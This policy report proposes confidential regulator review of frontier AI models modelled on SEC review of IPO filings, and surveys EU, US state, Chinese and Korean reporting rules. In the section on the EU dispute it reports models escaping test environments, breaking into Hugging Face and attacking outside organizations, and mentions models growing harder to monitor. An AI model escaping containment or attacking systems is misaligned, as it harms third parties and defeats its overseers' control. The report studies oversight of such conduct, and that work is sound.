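# Confidential review of frontier AI models before launch, on the model of SEC filing review

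## What confidential filing review is and what it would mean for AI models

In confidential filing review, a company sends a government agency a draft of a document it must later publish, and the agency's staff comment on the draft in private. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that oversees the sale of shares and other investments, offers this review to companies about to sell shares to the public. The same procedure could apply to the most capable AI models. A developer would file its evidence about a new model with a regulator before launch, answer the regulator's questions, and publish some of the exchange afterwards.

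### How a company files to sell shares

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Under US law, the company must register the sale with the SEC unless it qualifies for an exemption. According to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, the company registers by filing a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Most of the statement is the prospectus, which is written for investors. It describes the company's business, risks, management and significant lawsuits, and includes accounts with an outside auditor's opinion on them.

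SEC staff read the statement and may send the company a comment letter, which is a list of written questions and requests. They may ask for background to help them understand a passage, for clearer wording, or for facts the company left out. The company answers each comment in a reply letter and amends the filing where necessary, and the staff often send more comments. SpaceX received 56 comments in its first letter, in April 2026. *Post-mortem* (McKenna and Usvyatsky, 2026) reports an average of 22 for a recent sample of 50 IPOs. The SEC repeatedly asked SpaceX why it did not report its monthly active users. Once the company has resolved the comments, it asks the SEC to declare the statement effective, and it may sell the shares after the SEC does so.

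Companies used to go through this process in public. In 2012 Congress let smaller "emerging growth companies" submit a draft registration statement for nonpublic review, and in 2017 the SEC opened the procedure to every company, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *Securities and Exchange Commission Expands Nonpublic Review Process for Draft Registration Statements*. The draft at first stays off EDGAR, the SEC's public database, so a company can abandon its offering at that stage without having shown its accounts to competitors. KPMG's *SEC to spur capital formation with new accommodations* describes one condition: the company has to promise to publish the statement and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors.

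Two companies that own leading AI laboratories used the procedure in 2026. One was SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The other was Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models and announced on June 1 that it had submitted a draft. Anthropic filed its registration statement publicly on October 26, so for almost five months the public knew that a draft existed but could not read it. Some of the companies that would have to file their models therefore already have experience with this kind of review, although their SEC filings described their businesses to potential investors.

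### What a developer knows about a new model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon or evading human control. The definition covers models that only might have these capabilities because a developer may not know what a model can do until long after training it. Lawmakers need a threshold they can measure in advance, and they have often based it on training computation, typically 10^26 operations.

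Developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities or behavior. Some test knowledge and skill. In others, called red-teaming, people try to get past the model's safeguards as an attacker would. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates what a thorough set of evaluations would cover in biology: whether the model can identify the most hazardous agents a person could obtain, whether it can explain how to acquire one, and how much it adds to what people can already do without AI.

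A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is acceptably safe in a stated use. It gives grounds for deciding whether to release the model, which a list of test scores alone does not. For example, a developer might claim that selling access to its model will not materially help anyone build a biological weapon. It could argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge and cite its evaluations. Or it could concede that the model has the knowledge, argue that the safeguards keep users from reaching it, and cite red-teamers' failure to get past them. Only the second argument would fail if somebody found a reliable way around the safeguards. Laying out the argument this way lets a reader see which piece of evidence to challenge.

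Outsiders usually get the system card, a public document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at launch. Competitors and would-be attackers read it too, which limits how much detail a careful developer can include.

### The proposal

Before making a new model available to outside users, a developer would send a regulator a confidential pre-deployment filing containing its evaluation results and safety case. The regulator's staff would read the filing and reply with written comments. The developer would answer the comments, running further tests where necessary, and amend the filing. It would then launch the model, and a version of the record would become public.

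| Stage | Selling shares | Launching a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Draft registration statement | Pre-deployment filing |
| Comments | SEC staff ask for clearer or fuller disclosure | Regulator's staff ask for missing tests, clearer claims or better evidence |
| Amendment | Company revises the statement | Developer revises the filing, and perhaps the safeguards |
| End of review | SEC declares the statement effective | Developer deploys the model |
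| Publication | Statement and drafts before the sale, letters afterwards | Edited version of the filing and letters after launch |

Kolt and colleagues proposed something close to the first half of this in 2024. In their scheme, developers report how they build and deploy their models, what risks and harms they have found, and how they address those risks and harms. The government receives all of this information. Other participating developers and selected independent experts receive only the material on risks, harms and remedies, so that trade secrets stay with the government. The SEC's practice would add a written back-and-forth and the eventual publication of that exchange.

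### Disclosure review and merit review

The SEC practices disclosure review, which checks whether a filing is complete and clear, rather than merit review, which judges whether a product is good or safe enough to sell. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), its staff do "not evaluate the merits" of a transaction, so a company with terrible prospects may sell its shares as long as it describes those prospects properly. The staff also do not guarantee that the filing is accurate. The company and the others who prepare it remain responsible for that.

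Disclosure review still gives SEC staff the power to delay a sale. They will not declare a registration statement effective if they have reason to think it materially incomplete or inaccurate, and the company cannot sell the securities until the statement is effective. That control over timing can also lead an agency into merit review. A lawyer writing in Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) recalls a client of about thirty years ago that wanted a clause sending shareholder disputes to private arbitration. SEC staff made the client delete the clause before they would speed up the effective date. They objected to the clause itself, although there was no problem with its disclosure. In a policy statement of September 2025, the SEC ended this practice and told its staff to consider only whether the company adequately discloses such a clause.

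Many people want merit review for AI. Anderljung and colleagues treat disclosure to regulators as one building block of regulation and licensing as part of another, which is making developers comply with safety standards. They want the assessed risk to determine whether a developer deploys a model at all, and how. But they think licenses are probably justified only for the riskiest activities, where the evidence points to large-scale harm and milder tools look inadequate. They also noted in 2023 that nobody yet had a robust and comprehensive set of evaluations on which to base the standards. Disclosure review is attractive in practice because it can work without such standards. A regulator has to know how safe a model must be before it can refuse a license, but it can send a comment letter as soon as it notices that the developer tested the model only with its safeguards on, or drew a conclusion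 that the results don't support.

The distinction between reviewing a disclosure and judging the model is harder to maintain when the filing contains a safety case. A company selling shares does not have to argue that they are a good buy, so SEC staff can review the prospectus without considering that question. But a safety case is an argument that the model is acceptably safe. Staff who check whether the evidence supports that conclusion are reviewing the quality of a disclosure, but they are also close to judging the model. A statute could still deny them the power to block a launch, but it could hardly prevent them from forming a view of the model's safety.

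### Where the two cases differ

Investors and journalists can read a registration statement before the sale and the SEC's comment letters some weeks after it, so they may catch what the SEC's staff missed. In May 2026 McKenna and Usvyatsky compared SpaceX's confidential draft, which had since been made public, with the final version and inferred from the changes what the SEC had probably asked for. The letters came out in July and confirmed several of their inferences, including those about user numbers and shareholders' rights. An AI regulator would often be the only reader outside the company. Kolt and colleagues would let only government see the list of a model's training data or the locations of the data centers that trained it, and the full results of a weapons evaluation should not be posted on a public database. If the regulator's staff misread this material, probably nobody would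 correct them. They would therefore need more technical skill than reviewers whose work investors and journalists can check, and Kolt and colleagues warn that governments will need significant time and talent to build that capacity.

On the other hand, an AI regulator with access to a model could check a filing by repeating the developer's evaluation or trying one that the developer never ran. SEC staff can't test a prospectus this way, so they work from documents and the company's answers. Aviation may be the better precedent here, since, as Kolt and colleagues point out, its regulators have the authority to inspect new aircraft technology for themselves. But Anderljung and colleagues caution that models can behave differently in testing and in use, and that people find ways to get more out of a model after its release. A successful retest would therefore make a filing more believable without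 establishing that the model is safe.

The SEC also has help from private lawsuits. Investors who believe a company misled them when they bought its shares can generally sue the company and certain insiders, often in a class action on behalf of many buyers, according to the law firm Baker Botts. This gives companies a reason to be careful even with passages that SEC reviewers won't question. The threat of such suits is weaker than it was. SpaceX's bylaws prohibit shareholder class actions and send some disputes to arbitration, though litigation over whether such terms are enforceable is expected, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

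Nobody buys anything in reliance on a confidential filing about a model, so it is unclear who could sue if the filing were false. Liability may even deter honest reporting. Kolt and colleagues worry that a developer that reports a danger gives evidence to future plaintiffs, and that a duty to disclose test results could discourage rigorous testing. They suggest protecting developers from liability that arises from their reports and punishing those that misreport, negligently or on purpose. The regulator would then have to do much of the enforcement that investors' lawyers do for the SEC.

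A person who reads a prospectus and dislikes the risks can keep her money, but an AI model can harm people who never dealt with its developer and had no chance to decline. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported that SpaceX's filing listed, among its business risks, allegations that people had used its AI products to make explicit images without consent. It is proper to tell investors that such images could bring lawsuits or cause the company to lose access to some markets, but doing so does not protect the people in the images. Disclosure to buyers works as a safeguard when they bear the risk themselves, but when strangers bear it, somebody has to read the filing on their behalf and be able to act on it. This is the best argument for giving an AI regulator more power than SEC staff have over a share offering.

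### What a designer has to decide

Anyone who wanted to set up such a review would have to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. How does the SEC's procedure work in practice, and which parts of it depend on the market around it?
2. Should the review grow out of reporting duties that developers already have, out of voluntary arrangements with government, or out of a new statute?
3. Which models must developers file, and when? Is it early enough to file before the public launch if the developer's own staff have been using the model for months?
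4. What goes into the filing, and who signs it?
5. How does the regulator keep it from thieves, competitors and people who request government records?
6. What may the staff ask for, and do comments of this kind change anything that matters?
7. Who checks that the filing is true?
8. When does the review have to end, and what happens if the staff and the developer still disagree?
9. How much of the record becomes public after launch, and who decides what to cut?
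10. Would all this make a launch safer than a system card alone does, by enough to justify the delay?

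## How an IPO filing passes through confidential SEC review

### Who can submit a draft

Confidential review rests partly on SEC staff policy and partly on the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012. The act set up the procedure for emerging growth companies, according to Debevoise's *SEC Expands Accommodations for Issuers Submitting Draft Registration Statements* (2025). At the time, these were companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue. The act added section 6(e) to the Securities Act of 1933, the main federal law on selling new shares. Section 6(e) also shields these companies' drafts from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request government records. In return, a company must publish its drafts before its roadshow, the series of meetings at which it presents the offering to large investors. Congress first required at least 21 days between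 publication and the roadshow, then cut the minimum to 15 in 2015.

In July 2017, under SEC chairman Jay Clayton, the SEC staff extended confidential review to larger companies through a staff policy. The policy covered IPOs, a company's first registration of securities for an exchange listing, and some further offerings within 12 months of the first, according to Goodwin's *SEC Staff Expands Draft Registration Statement Accommodations* (2025). In March 2025 the staff dropped the 12-month limit and accepted more types of form. *Corp Fin Enhances Draft Registration Statement Accommodations* (2025) reports that they also let companies leave out some details about their underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, so that a review can start earlier.

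A large company gets less protection from this policy than a small one gets from the statute. The FOIA exemption in section 6(e) covers only emerging growth companies. Other companies must request confidential treatment under an SEC rule, and the SEC doesn't decide whether the request is valid until somebody asks to see the material. SpaceX invoked this rule on the cover of its *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1* (2026). An AI regulator could likewise start reviewing models in confidence without waiting for legislation, but developers would have only the weaker protection.

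### From the draft to the first letter

In legal terms, a company "submits" a draft and only later "files" a registration statement. Nobody has to sign a draft, and the company pays no registration fee until it files publicly. The space for a registration number on the cover of SpaceX's draft was blank. SEC staff still expect a substantially complete document with audited accounts. Knowingly lying to an agency about something material is a federal crime, whether in a draft or a public filing.

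The draft goes to one of several offices in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, each specializing in certain industries. The office depends on the company's industry code, as the SEC's *Division of Corporation Finance* explains. Anthropic's code is 7372, for packaged software. SpaceX builds rockets but listed 7370, for computer programming and data processing. Usually one examiner reads the filing and a second staff member reviews the work for consistency, according to Cooley's *Corp Fin summary of SEC review process*.

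SEC staff generally review every IPO, but they don't review everything that public companies file. The SEC keeps its criteria for selecting filings secret to protect the integrity of the process. The staff may read a filing from cover to cover, look only at the accounts, or check a few specific items.

SEC staff take about four weeks to send the first comment letter. In 2016 they averaged 25.5 days, according to Mondaq's *IPO Prospectuses*. SpaceX submitted its draft on March 30, 2026, and the staff sent their first letter 25 days later, on April 24.

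Each letter gives the names and phone numbers of the staff who worked on it, and a company that doesn't understand a comment should call them before replying. Often the company's explanation is enough to settle a comment. A company that disagrees with a comment can ask the chief of the office to reconsider, and it can bring in the division's director at any stage. Neither step requires a formal procedure.

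Otherwise the company revises its draft. SpaceX sent its *Confidential Draft Submission No. 2* (2026) on May 7, 13 days after the first letter. The staff then follow up on the company's answers and comment on any new material, typically within two weeks, according to Deloitte's *A Roadmap to Initial Public Offerings*. SpaceX went through four rounds. McKenna and Usvyatsky cite an average of three to five letters for IPOs between 2016 and early 2018, so that number was ordinary, though the first letter was unusually long.

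### What the staff ask about

SpaceX received 56 opening comments, more than any of the 50 IPOs in the recent sample, which received between a handful and 45. Other large or complicated companies have received about as many, or more. McKenna and Usvyatsky list the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase (55 in 2020), the catering company Aramark (84 in 2013) and the Chinese online retailer Alibaba (86 in 2014). Small companies can also receive many comments. Audit Analytics' *Common Topics in IPO Comment Letters* found that Yulong Eco-Materials, a small Chinese maker of building products, received 121, the most for 2013 to 2015.

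The average number of comments in a first letter fell from 39 in 2013 to 27 in 2015 and 20 in early 2018, according to Audit Analytics' *SEC's Focus in IPO Comment Letters*, which connects the decline to a policy of commenting only when a disclosure needs significant clarification. The average of 22 in the recent sample suggests that the number has since stayed about the same.

Mayer Brown's *IPO Prospectuses* (2024), a guide for companies' lawyers, covers the most common subjects. Some comments are about form: the staff want plainer English, or the written consent of an expert whom the prospectus cites. Others concern the substance, and the SpaceX letters contain examples of several types:

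- **Business measures.** Besides monthly active users, the staff asked about other measures of performance that SpaceX had left out.
- **Risks.** SpaceX changed its description of the risks to investors after the staff commented on it.
- **Shareholders' rights.** The staff's comments also led to changes in what SpaceX told investors about their rights.
- **Accounting.** The staff commented on the useful lives of SpaceX's property and equipment, meaning the number of years over which it spreads their cost. They also commented on revenue recognition, the rules for when a company may count a sale as revenue.

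The comment on useful lives is probably the closest to what an AI regulator would need to ask. If a company assumes its equipment will last longer, its yearly costs fall and its profits rise, even though the business hasn't changed. An evaluation score can likewise depend on an assumption the developer chose, such as how many attempts the model got at each task. Readers can't interpret either number without knowing the assumption behind it, and a reviewer can ask for that assumption without having a view on what the number should be.

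Some of the SEC staff's comments on the SpaceX filing led to no changes, according to McKenna and Usvyatsky. Comparing the first draft with the final version would not reveal that the staff had raised those points. A later section considers whether the comments that do lead to changes make a filing more useful.

### Public filing, effectiveness and release of the letters

Once the company is ready to go ahead, it publicly files the registration statement along with the earlier drafts. SpaceX did this on May 20, 51 days after its first submission. The public filing starts the 15-day wait before the roadshow. A company that holds no roadshow has to file publicly at least 15 days before it wants the statement to take effect, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

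Investors can now read the prospectus, but not the comment letters. The staff can keep commenting on the registration statement, and the company can keep amending it, until the SEC declares it effective.

The SEC does not endorse an offering when it declares the registration statement effective, and the law requires companies to say so. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the SEC has not "approved or disapproved of these securities" or vouched for the prospectus, and that it is a crime to claim otherwise. An AI law could require a similar notice in the system card of every model that had gone through review. Without one, a developer might advertise that the government had cleared its model, even though the staff had only finished asking questions about the documents it submitted.

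The SEC has published comment letters and companies' replies on EDGAR since May 2005. At first it waited at least 45 days after a review ended. In 2011 it announced that at the start of 2012 it would shorten the minimum wait to 20 business days. The letters often come later than that. SpaceX's appeared 31 days after its shares began trading, and those of the design-software company Figma took 56 days in 2025.

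The letters therefore come too late for anyone who buys in the offering, but they are still useful to later investors. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group was waiting for the letters to see whether the staff had asked about impairment testing, which checks whether an asset is still worth the value recorded in the accounts. Lawyers also read old letters to find out what the staff are likely to ask their clients, and guides like Mayer Brown's depend on them. If an AI regulator kept all its letters secret, each developer would have to learn what the staff wanted by going through the process itself.

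### Why companies take the comments seriously

The staff's everyday power over a company is that it can delay the offering. By law a registration statement takes effect automatically 20 days after filing, but companies normally put a clause on the cover that postpones this until the SEC acts, as Anthropic's amendment did. A company could omit the clause, but it would then be selling shares under a document the staff still disputed, and few underwriters would want to be involved. While a company waits, market conditions may worsen, and accounts more than about four and a half months old generally need updating.

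If a filing has serious deficiencies, the staff can send the company a letter saying they will defer the review until the company fixes them. The SEC's *Division to Release through EDGAR Serious Deficiencies Letters* (2018) announced that these letters would be made public too.

Section 11 of the Securities Act gives companies a different reason to be careful. If a registration statement misstated an important fact when it became effective, or left out one that it needed, people who bought the shares can sue. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them or that they read the passage. Besides the company, they can sue the directors, the officers who signed the statement, the underwriters, and experts such as auditors for the parts they certified. All of these defendants except the company can defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable care. Damages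 are limited to the offering price of the shares. For Anthropic's IPO of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, the theoretical maximum is about $93.5 billion.

Underwriters, directors and auditors are themselves liable for errors in the prospectus, so they and their lawyers check it before the SEC sees it and keep checking until the sale. This probably explains much of why a fairly small staff can review a long prospectus in four weeks. A pre-deployment filing for an AI model would arrive without those checks unless a law created them, because no bank or auditor now stands to lose money if a safety case is wrong.

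Liability under section 11 depends on what the registration statement said when it became effective, so the company can usually fix an honest mistake in a draft by filing another amendment. This makes it fairly safe for a company to be corrected during confidential review. A statute for AI models could copy this by holding the developer liable for the version of the filing that stands at launch, while still punishing deliberate lies at any stage. The later release of the letters discourages evasive answers, because investors' lawyers can see that the staff asked about a problem and that the company avoided the question.

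The SEC can also issue a stop order, which suspends a registration statement that turns out to be false or misleading. It must first give the company notice and the chance of a hearing. The SEC seldom needs a stop order before the registration statement takes effect, because the staff can keep the company waiting. Once the statement is in effect, the staff lose that power, but the SEC can still issue a stop order, which makes further sales under the statement illegal.

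None of these powers is meant for stopping an offering because it looks like a bad deal. On June 9, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay SpaceX's IPO. In *Letter to SEC re SpaceX IPO* (2026), she raised concerns about the company's valuation and accounting and argued that the SEC had to act to protect investors. SpaceX went public three days later. The staff can press a company on its accounting, since investors rely on it, but not on whether its shares are overpriced.

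### Anthropic's IPO, June to November 2026

Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft IPO filing on June 1, 2026, and announced it the same day under an SEC rule that lets a company disclose only very limited details about a planned offering. The announcement gave no price or number of shares. Anthropic wrote that the draft "gives us the option to go public after the SEC completes its review."

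The company was far too large to use section 6(e), which covers only emerging growth companies. It put its annualized revenue at $47 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic races toward a Wall Street debut with a confidential SEC filing* (2026), and it left the box for emerging growth companies unticked on the cover of its November amendment. So it must have used the staff policy that dates from 2017.

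| Step | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential draft | March 30 | June 1 |
| First comment letter | April 24 | Not yet public |
| Public registration statement | May 20 | October 26 |
| First day of trading | June 12 | November 19 |
| Release of comment letters | July 13 | About December 17 at the earliest |
| Days from draft to trading | 74 | 171 |

Anthropic's filing stayed private for 147 days, almost three times as long as SpaceX's. The SEC staff may have had more questions, or Anthropic may have finished answering them early and waited for a good time to sell shares. It had said in June that the offering would depend on market conditions. The dates on the letters should show which explanation is right.

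Anthropic launched its roadshow on November 10, exactly 15 days after the public filing, and planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The same day, it filed its second amendment, with a long passage on the cover about who controls the company. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose a majority of the directors. On most other matters, a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes. Some investors would dislike both arrangements, but under disclosure review a company may keep them as long as it explains them clearly.

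The SEC declared the statement effective on November 18. That day Anthropic set the price at $83 a share, above the range it had given investors, and raised the number of shares to 980 million. Trading began on Nasdaq on November 19. Anthropic said that by the time the sale closed on November 20, the underwriters had used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Without those shares, the offering had grown from at most about $64 billion when the roadshow began to about $81 billion eight days later.

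## Starting from existing law: what AI developers must already report

Frontier developers already send governments some of what a pre-deployment filing would contain, though usually at launch or later. The European Union, California and South Korea have laws in force aimed at the most capable models. New York and Illinois have passed laws that start to apply in January 2027. China requires companies to register generative AI services before releasing them to the public.

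### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that are among the most capable and could do large-scale damage. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, the usual trigger is training compute of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

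The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these duties into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it must demonstrate compliance another way and can expect more questions from the Office.

Signatories write a Model Report for each new model, which contains:

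- the developer's argument that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would stop holding
- all evaluation results relevant to those risks, including how the developer scored each test and how it drew out the model's abilities
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safeguards and their limitations
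- any available reports by outside evaluators, or a justification for not using one
- an outline of how the developer means to develop the model further over the next six months.

The first item is a safety case, though it isn't called one. The second gives the assumptions behind each score, so the Office doesn't have to ask for them. The samples show the Office what the model did to earn its score, and the Office can ask for more of them.

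However, although a developer must write the report before putting the model on the EU market, it need only give the Office access by the day of launch. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report at that point and the full one up to 15 business days later. If the AI Office took about four weeks to respond, as SEC staff usually do, its first questions about the full report would arrive four to seven weeks after launch.

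The Office does receive a signatory's framework earlier. This document describes how the company assesses and limits risk. The company must settle it at least two weeks before launch, then send it to the Office within five business days. But the framework describes general methods, so it won't show how a particular model performed.

Developers send both documents to the Office unredacted, except where national security law requires cuts to the Model Report. The AI Act's confidentiality rules protect both documents. Developers must publish a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary leaves out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the safeguards.

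### What the AI Office can do with the report

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, when it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model in extreme cases.

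The Office is much stronger than the SEC's reviewers in one respect, because it can decide that a model is too dangerous and order it off the market. But it lacks their power to make a company wait. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in July that advanced models must be evaluated before they go on the EU market (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*), though the developer arranges that evaluation. Stan writes that the Commission can also evaluate models before release, but the launch goes ahead unless the Commission chooses to step in.

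The Office first used its new powers on August 24, when it sent formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Developers whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that more than thirty companies received requests and that misleading answers can lead to a fine.

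A request of this kind is a lot like a comment letter. The main differences are that the company may have been selling the model for months when the request arrives, and that the AI Act does not provide for publishing the correspondence afterwards.

The Office would need more people to read every Model Report as closely as SEC staff read an IPO filing. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

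### The dispute over models still in testing

The first serious test of the EU's powers concerns incidents involving models that were not on the market at the time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations.

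According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI may still have met this deadline, since a company could publish a blog post and then report to the Office before the five days are up.

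Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily. The Office reportedly judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It asked, among other things, whether developers test their models in environments the models can't break out of. By late November the Commission was also asking how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

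On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly starting that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The investigations may fail on a point of law. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and lawyers doubt that the act covers what happened in these tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The Code partly supports this view, because its signatories recognize that they should assess risk throughout a model's life, including before launch. But the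 Code is voluntary, and the Office can't fine a company for conduct the act doesn't cover.

A regulator whose authority begins when a model goes on sale has little legal basis for asking about it before then. Anyone using the AI Act as a template for pre-launch review would have to extend it explicitly to unreleased models.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The California Department of Technology explains that this count includes later fine-tuning. "Large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have additional duties.

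A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with third parties and protects its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessment of those risks. No official reads either document before publication. The developer may cut trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

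The state receives two other kinds of report in private, and SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Both go to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the Office of Emergency Services. One is the incident report, due within 15 days. Developers must report only a few kinds of incident, most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe. If a model broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, its developer would probably have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls.

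In the other private report, the developer summarizes any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The summary is due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. This is the closest California comes to a pre-deployment filing, because the summary can cover a model that nobody outside the company has used. But the developer doesn't send the evidence behind the summary, and a model could go from first internal use to public launch between two summaries. SB 53 also sets up no procedure for officials to comment on what they receive.

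The framework is binding once published. Kodama and Chen note that a developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

In an early allegation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating the law by launching its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against the company's intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A reviewer who had read the framework before the launch could have asked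 OpenAI which meaning it intended.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have been a form of merit review, with courts judging the model after the fact. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version dropped the prohibition and follows SB 53 closely.

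Kodama and Chen identify two main differences from California: New York wants more detail in the frameworks, and it wants to hear about incidents sooner. The deadlines under the three regimes vary considerably:

| Law | Time allowed for a first incident report |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
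| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours |

Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It too applies mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring these developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Otherwise the three laws are very similar in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), so all three states probably divide public frameworks from private incident reports in much the same way.

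Neither New York nor Illinois has a compliance record yet. Illinois's disclosure and whistleblower provisions start in January 2027, and its framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois audit puts an outsider inside the company, which neither SB 53 nor SEC review does. But the compliance audit is annual and not timed to model launches, so a developer that releases several models a year could launch most of them before an auditor looks at how it handled any of them.

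### China and South Korea

China requires a review before launch, mostly of the content of a model's output. Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, the company submits the material through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and must register before opening the service to the public. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but keeps the filings private, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

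The measures prohibit, among other things, content that incites people to subvert state power. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, companies had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and meet a 90% pass rate on a sample. This is merit review, and it works as a routine procedure because the state has decided what a good answer is. No regulator has a comparable answer key for whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model used only internally.

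South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 32 requires companies whose systems exceed a compute threshold, which a decree sets at 10^26 operations, to assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and to set up a way of handling safety incidents. They must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but the article does not require them to do so before launch or to publish what they submit. The maximum fine under the act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year for fines.

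### How close the EU comes to confidential review

The EU's system is closest to the proposal. Its Model Report contains most of what a pre-deployment filing would need, the Office receives it in confidence, and officials can ask questions the company must answer. China's review is better timed, but it covers different risks and ends in permission to operate.

The current rules lack a period before launch in which the Office reads the report and the developer responds. Adding one might delay launch less than expected, because the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, which is long enough for a first round of comments at the SEC's pace. If developers sent the Office a draft Model Report at the start of that period, its staff could comment on the choice of tests and the structure of the safety case while the evaluators worked. The draft would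 lack the final results, so the Office would have to review those in a second round.

An earlier deadline would not make the report more reliable. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, The Future Society and two other advocacy groups point out that the most demanding EU duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. The Code provides for publishing a summary of the report but not of the Office's questions, so readers could see the developer's conclusions without learning which ones the Office had challenged.

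## Starting from voluntary review: the US arrangements of 2026

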